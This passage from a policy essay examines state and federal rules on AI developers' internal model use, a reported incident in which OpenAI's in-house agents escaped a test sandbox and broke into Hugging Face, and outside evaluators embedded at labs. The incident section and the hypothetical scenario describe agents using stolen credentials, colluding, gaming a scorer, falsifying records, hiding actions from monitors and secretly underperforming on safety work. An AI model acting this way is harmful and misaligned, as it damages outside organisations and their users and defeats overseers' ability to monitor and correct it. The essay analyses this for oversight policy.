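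New York gave the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office may make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information about in-house models without a new statute. It may also share the summaries of in-house risk with other parts of government, while California's and Illinois's provisions on sharing mention incident reports but not the summaries.

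RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer whose staff and computers were all in California could avoid RAISE by using a model only in-house, much as it could avoid the EU's AI Act.

Illinois's biggest addition is an annual audit by an outside firm. The firm must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains both the framework and the summaries on internal use. It may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and copy nothing, which is a sensible way to protect trade secrets. The firm and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor, and the state gets a redacted report. The audit tests whether the company followed its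 procedures, which may themselves be weak, and the Act does not require the auditor to run the model.

### Early implementation

California's law has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders still know little about what developers have filed. From 1 January 2027, the state must report anonymized, aggregated information on incidents each year, but the report does not have to cover developers' summaries of risk from internal use.

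The approach has support from people who disagree about regulation generally. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. (One of the co-authors has since joined the office that administers SB 53, and another has joined Anthropic.)

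The parts of California's approach that verify developers' claims are less developed than the parts that rely on trust. Ziosi and co-authors think the state needs to get better at evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They consider some basic questions still open, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

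On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The blogger Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the agencies had to make recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. California has also passed two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

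### Three gaps and how the laws deal with them

Kwon and Casper, whose review predates the Illinois law, found three weaknesses in how SB 53, RAISE, the EU's rules and a federal bill handle internal deployment.

The first is unclear scope, and in the state laws Kwon and Casper object mainly to the word "extensively", which none of the statutes defines. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. They are right that the word is vague, but it determines only when a company must review its safeguards before using a model in-house. The duties to manage and summarize risk refer to "internal use", so a developer cannot avoid them by arguing that its use is not extensive.

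One option Kwon and Casper describe is to define scope by what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A limit on the total computing used to run the model would be easier to check but might have little to do with risk.

Kwon and Casper also think assessments go out of date too quickly. A model on sale comes in fixed versions because customers need it to stay the same for a while, but a company can retrain an in-house model daily, connect it to other systems or make several variants of it. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and changes throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting. None of the three states handles this well, because they all rely on quarterly summaries and let the developer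 decide which changes to a model are substantial. Illinois's annual audit won't help much with a system that changes weekly. Kwon and Casper consider requiring a new assessment when a model gains a particular ability or a new high-stakes use.

The third problem is that regulators lack information. They receive summaries without the underlying test results or logs, and have no routine way to check those summaries. California has no register of the companies its law covers. New York and Illinois will have one, but a list of companies doesn't show which models those companies run. Only Illinois provides for independent checks, starting in 2028.

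Kwon and Casper do not endorse particular fixes, but one they consider is giving regulators the underlying data as well. The penalties they mention for breaking the rules are fines proportional to revenue, a ban on releasing products until in-house systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe those systems. The release ban would be a strong incentive to comply, but it would have no effect on a company that did not plan to sell anything.

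### Federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they release anything. But the bill enforces this duty by forbidding non-compliant developers to deploy, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not stop them from using their models in-house.

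Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for a system that never leaves the company. The Department could demand the system's weights, a far greater power than any of the three states has, but it would first have to know that the system existed. A developer could run such a system for years without the government finding out, unless an employee reported it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes regulating developers' internal use of AI in its own right. Developers would file confidential disclosures on AI research automation every quarter and whenever something material changed, and an annual report would give the public aggregate information. Government examiners and accredited private verifiers would check developers. In the final phase, the government would assign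 a verifier for each area of risk so that companies did not pick their own.

In October the group was promoting a framework that would have firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

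This proposal would address much of what Kwon and Casper criticize. A developer would have to report on a model that helps build its successor even if it never released either, and it would have to report material changes without waiting for the end of the quarter. The rule would still depend heavily on who decides whether a change is material.

Congress could also override the state laws with federal law. Two attempts to pre-empt state AI laws in this way had already failed when the White House published a policy framework in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration wants a single "minimally burdensome" federal standard and has named RAISE among the state laws it considers harmful. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued another executive order on AI in June, and that Representatives Jay Obernolte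 and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

None of this has displaced the state laws so far, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding them. Some developers have reasons to prefer the current laws to a fight over them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

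Each state also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. But if Congress overrode the state laws and, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, enforced its own rules only when a model left the company, internal deployment would lose most of the American oversight it now has.

### Six months with an unreleased model

Suppose a large developer with staff in all three states starts using a new frontier model in-house on 1 March 2027 and retires it on 31 August without releasing it. The company assesses the model's risks before staff get access and files its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. In April it retrains the model and connects it to the internet. On 10 May its safety staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring system, and conclude that this materially increases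 catastrophic risk. The table gives the latest date on which each state would hear about it.

| Date in 2027 | In the company | California learns | New York learns | Illinois learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | The model is in training | The company's published framework | The framework, and that the company is a frontier developer | That the company is a frontier developer |
| 1 March | Staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
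| 31 March | The first quarter ends | A summary of the risk assessment | The same | The same |
| 20 April | The model is retrained and goes online | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 13 May | Three days have passed since the discovery | Nothing yet | An incident report | An incident report |
| 25 May | Fifteen days have passed | An incident report | No new report | No new report |
| 30 June | The second quarter ends | A second summary, if there is a new assessment | The same | The same |
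| 31 August | The company retires the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The model has been in use for a month before any state receives a document that might concern it. This document need not name the model, because the statutes require a summary of risk from the internal use of the company's "models" and do not prescribe its contents. A developer in California could have chosen to report every six months, if that counts as reasonable, and its first summary might have arrived after the model was retired. New York and Illinois would have had to agree to such a schedule.

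The company does not tell any state when it connects the model to the internet, although that is when the model becomes able to affect strangers. If the company decided that the change did not need a new assessment, the June summary might not mention it either. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the company might have to disclose the April change separately if the model was helping to automate AI research.

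The incident reports depend on what the safety staff concluded in May. If they had decided that the deception was a harmless quirk, the company would not have had to report it anywhere. A safety team member who disagreed would have had legal protection for going to the Attorney General in California or Illinois, but a colleague in New York would have had none under RAISE.

The public would learn the least. It could read the framework, which describes the company's general approach. The incident might also appear, without the company's name, in the annual reports that California and New York publish from January 2028. Illinois would not have to publish its first report until January 2029. If the company had released the model on 1 September instead of retiring it, it would have had to publish a transparency report by then, but that report could have omitted the six months of internal use.

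A year later the same model would get somewhat more scrutiny, because an Illinois auditor could check whether the company had followed its own procedure before giving staff access. The audit is annual, so the findings might come after the company had retired the model.

These three legislatures have rejected a blanket private sphere for in-house AI. They make developers answer to the state for a model before it has injured anyone, even if no customer has ever used it. Yet in this example the developer wrote the framework, decided when to assess the model, summarized its own assessments and judged whether the events of May were an incident. Until the Illinois audits begin, a state that doubts the developer's account will have to rely on someone on the safety team to raise the same doubts.

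## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's internal models, July 2026

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and data. Hugging Face staff were the first people outside OpenAI to notice what the models were doing, and they had no part in the test that led to the break-in.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment with no direct internet access. In a technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release and that only a few employees used. A version of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

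### From the first signs to the full account

OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face before. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent used somebody else's Hugging Face access token to try to get a missing file of protein data that it needed. On 26 May other agents used other people's tokens to set up a repository and a small application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence linking the events of 26 May to the intrusion that Hugging Face later disclosed.

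On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The next day agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems Hugging Face uses to serve customers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not yet know whose agents they were, but it had reported them to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

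On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity, which turned out to be agents attacking OpenAI's own network. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It first called the research model a "pre-release" model, then explained a week later that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It published its full account on 26 August.

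### The damage at Hugging Face and elsewhere

The agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal services. They also copied a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and one agent put a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many people.

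OpenAI found that its agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical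 and outside their task.

Copies of a model can fail together. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the shared message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so a risk estimate based on a single agent would have been far too low.

### What OpenAI changed and what outsiders could examine

OpenAI shut down the hacking test and locked away the research model's weights. By 25 July it had stopped training and running that model and others derived from it. It also paused some aspects of AI training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

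OpenAI then restricted its research systems' network access and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The monitoring had concentrated on coding agents that staff used, and now also covers the training and testing of frontier models. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

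These are sensible changes, though OpenAI could drop them later, since they are only company policy.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also let three researchers from AI safety organizations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend a total of six days on its premises. It asked them to explain how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, except the basic terms of the arrangement. The researchers reported that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

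The terms excluded the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Outsiders therefore learned very little about why OpenAI let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, although they learned a great deal about the agents.

### Whether anyone had to report it

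No American law appears to have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but under the statute that exclusion applies only to models that deceive their developer. The simpler explanation is that nobody was physically hurt and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

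Some agents falsified parts of their own records, which sounds like the deception that SB 53 covers. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents always reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. The law also requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A determined state official might have argued that this deception did, but California's officials evidently chose not to.

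New York's and Illinois's reporting duties do not begin until 2027. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, though perhaps mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer, but KQED found no comparable requirement for developers to publicly disclose breaches their models cause.

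### How officials responded

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill cites the incident as an example and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop internal hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The attorney general of Montana, the state with the Right to Compute Act, was among the signers.

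Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September. He considered it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). By then OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

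California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI about the risks and security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

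Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

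The Wolfenden committee called street soliciting a self-evident nuisance, but Bonta will have to prove his case, largely from OpenAI's own logs.

### Who was affected and who had agreed

The break-in contradicts the private-sphere argument's claim that what a company does with an in-house model affects only the people inside. It affected Hugging Face, an outside company, even though access to the research model was about as restricted as it could be. The model was unreleased, ran on a system that OpenAI believed it had isolated, and was used by so few employees that an exemption based on the number of users might well have covered it.

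Hugging Face had not consented to the break-in. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was generous afterwards, saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", and the company has worked with OpenAI on the investigation. But forgiving the break-in does not amount to having consented to it, and Delangue could not have consented on behalf of the user whose private file the agents copied.

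The agents started in OpenAI's network, used accounts on other companies' services and an application belonging to Modal's customer, and reached the data of Hugging Face's users. Each of these organizations decides who may enter its own systems. OpenAI's internal policies can govern what its staff do, but they give the other organizations no say in the risks that OpenAI takes and no way to check that it keeps its promises. The law ordinarily covers relations between strangers, regardless of whose premises a problem starts on.

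The order of discovery also counts against leaving the matter to the developer. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was responsible, and OpenAI, whose records could have identified the attacker, did not know about the attack. Harm to its own systems finally prompted OpenAI to investigate. It then found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files, so it might have identified the victim without any help. But if the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, and the victim had been a small business without a security team, quite possibly nobody would have connected the attack to OpenAI.

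### A security failure in an unusual test

Someone who opposes external rules on internal deployment can reply that the break-in was a computer security lapse during a test with reduced safeguards, which is not typical of internal use, and that ordinary law already covers such incidents.

The test conditions mattered, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and had removed protections that its customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it supplies with its commercial coding agent could reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1 per cent of their previous rate.

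But OpenAI acknowledges that research work, including training, often runs without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products. The agent that tried a stranger's token in May was looking for protein data and had not been told to hack anything. Researchers told Axios that better security would not by itself prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). A security failure can also injure outsiders, as a leak from a chemical plant can.

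Someone who says that ordinary law covers the break-in has given up the claim that the test was a private matter. They can still claim that ordinary law is enough, which is more plausible for compensation than for prevention. Hugging Face could sue. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing deliberately would probably have committed a crime under the federal hacking statute, but no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Bonta sued four months after the damage, and he complains that his subpoenas produced little beyond public information and redacted messages.

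It is harder to say how typical the incident was. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious in its review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving several developers' agents, but some of these agents had only faked results.

Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems, Mission Local reports. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July.

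Developers do not publish how many tasks their in-house agents complete without trouble, but the number must be enormous, so the defender is probably right that break-ins on this scale are rare. Rarity is a good reason not to ban in-house models, but it does not justify exempting them from reporting, because a developer may not recognize such a break-in when it begins, just as OpenAI's staff did not on 27 June.

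The attorneys general told OpenAI to stop such tests, a much stronger demand than asking for a report. A permanent ban would be a mistake, because a developer that never tests its models' hacking abilities may release a dangerous one without knowing it. A temporary halt for one company is easier to defend, on Mill's view that a bad record can justify special restrictions. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is a stronger objection to reporting rules that would apply to it alone, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also got into other organizations' systems.

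## AI agents doing research inside developers, and who outside can check

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident, and better security might prevent another. But in-house AI also affects outsiders when it does what its developer wants.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first results from a biology group it had formed that spring. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents had "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. As of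 early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

### Ten working years in 21 hours

If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they worked 19,950 agent-hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this equals roughly ten years of full-time work.

An agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person would. It can read a long genetic record in seconds, which would make ten years an underestimate. But agents may also repeat one another's searches, wait for a database to respond, or spend hours on an idea a biologist would have dismissed at once. The number of candidates gives a slightly better sense of scale. A biologist who spent one hour on each of the 3,500 candidates would need 21 months, though the agents may not have examined each one that carefully.

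### The complaint from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers the dispute.

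Mill would not have thought the Copenhagen team had a grievance merely because Anthropic announced the finding first. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he argued that disappointed competitors have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Anthropic competed fairly if it found the enzymes independently, though using a customer's confidential results would have been close to treachery.

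The published finding looks the same either way. Anthropic holds the records that could settle the question, such as what went into Claude's training and what instructions the scientists gave. Its answer may well be true, and nothing public contradicts it. But the Copenhagen researchers have a legitimate question about work done inside Anthropic, and as outsiders they currently have to take the company's word for the answer.

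Other in-house work has affected far more people, mostly for the better. In July, Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, credits both to Claude Mythos, then unreleased. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used worldwide. In November, an unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, code that underlies the firmware of many servers. Google also found the flaw, and fixes may take months, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026).

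It is better that Anthropic and Google found the flaw than that criminals did. Still, until the manufacturers deliver fixes, the owners of those servers depend on the two companies to handle the details carefully. A benefit to strangers is no reason to restrict in-house work, but it does show that the work concerns people outside the company.

### How much AI research the models do

Developers also use agents for research on AI itself, where the effects on outsiders could be much larger.

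One measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), the evaluator METR put the time horizon on its mostly software tasks at about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. An agent that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to work unsupervised, but it is useful if someone can easily check its results.

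Developers' own statements support the same conclusion. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed a joint statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Such statements are hard to assess. The share of code that AI generates doesn't measure its share of the work, since a model may write a lot of code that no engineer would have bothered to write. A company may also have reason to exaggerate its models' role to impress investors, or to play it down to reassure regulators.

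### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence about a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

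The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

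The share of the acceleration that AI caused is even less certain. METR guesses about 80 per cent, which on the simplest reading means that without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate, rather than twice that rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

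However, progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI, a research group, examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and people can invent better training methods without help from AI. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat the earlier trend, the company credited human research, but conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

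Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which many of a company's problems lack. Even so, the low end of METR's range means some acceleration, and the middle means that Anthropic made about two years of progress at its former pace in one year.

### From in-house work to the product

A customer who buys an AI model also gets the results of the in-house work that produced it. An in-house model may write the software used to train its successor, generate training examples, suggest experiments, and help test the finished model.

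Each of these jobs can carry a fault into the product. If an in-house model generates thousands of subtly wrong examples, its successor may learn the same mistakes and expose them to customers who have never heard of the in-house model. Withdrawing that model afterwards would not correct its successor. Developers also cannot assume that a model will do its best to find such faults. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research.

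The speed of a developer's research affects even people who don't buy its products. Faster research could bring new medicines and new weapons sooner, and it leaves everyone less time to prepare for either. If a developer moves twice as fast, a quarterly report of the kind state laws require covers what used to be six months of progress.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, evaluators had little power to disclose their findings. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to report its results outside the companies. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these took place before deployment. Tests scheduled around deployment would miss a model that the company never intends to release.

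In February and March 2026, METR tried assessing companies rather than products. Several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The six staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed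 out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The new terms are clearly better than those for a review that METR published five days later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

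In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organizations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR's review under the older terms | METR staff inside Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three METR researchers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | The internal version of one report | Employee-like use of internal tools, though not unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
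| Right to publish | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any part | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can disclose that it has done so | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Who can end it | It ended with the review | Presumably either side, since no law requires it | Presumably either side, since no law requires it |

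### What the evaluators added

The public has already learned from this access that Anthropic was less certain about its speed-up from AI than its public report indicated. In that report, published in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, it put its central estimate just under two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but conceded that it could plausibly be above two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

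The public wording was more reassuring than the private report, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had earlier criticized Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

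Readers could check much less of the November assessment. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because every competitor would probably use a published method for speeding up AI research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR thought much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders cannot judge which interpretation is right without seeing that evidence.

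Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had argued for a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, competing developers can copy good safeguards and scientists with no stake in the industry can join the argument. Publication also makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator.

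### The case for leaving it voluntary

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. METR was inside Anthropic in August 2026, more than a year before Illinois's required audits begin. Anthropic also gave METR wider access than most statutes would, without a dispute over warrants or over whether model weights count as records. Employees may speak more freely to researchers their company invited than to officials who can fine it.

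There is also a scientific argument for waiting. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. For now, she would rather have investigators who form hypotheses and look for evidence inventively than auditors who work through a checklist. A law that set the checklist now might make companies spend years measuring the wrong things.

Those are good reasons not to prescribe the tests. They are weaker reasons for letting each company decide whether to be tested at all.

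### The case for a legal duty

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be free to stop inviting outside evaluators, whereas a bank cannot turn away its government examiner. The developers would be most tempted to stop when the findings were worst. Anthropic and other companies have promised to work with outside evaluators in an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but companies can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal requirement. Outside evaluators do not check companies that never volunteer.

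The arrangement may also make evaluators reluctant to embarrass developers, for fear of not being asked back. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it depends on developers for access and free computing. Its reviews show no sign of this reluctance, but a company can choose its evaluators, and a different one might be less willing to offend.

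A legal duty could also deal better with secrets, because a regulator doesn't compete with the company. An official with the right expertise could read all the evidence in confidence and question METR's interpretation. The public and the Copenhagen team would not see the evidence, but someone whose access didn't depend on the company's permission would have examined it.

The law would have drawbacks too. Government files can leak, agencies struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a developer, and companies may disclose only what the law requires. A badly written law could yield less information than METR gets now.

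They could avoid much of this by leaving the investigation to specialists and setting only its basic terms. Every large developer would have to admit a qualified evaluator for a set period and could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. The evaluator would choose its own methods and could take the unredacted evidence to a regulator, though the developer could keep trade secrets out of the published report. Anthropic would have to change fairly little, since METR's staff already have desks there, but the duty would matter more to a developer that had never admitted an outside evaluator.
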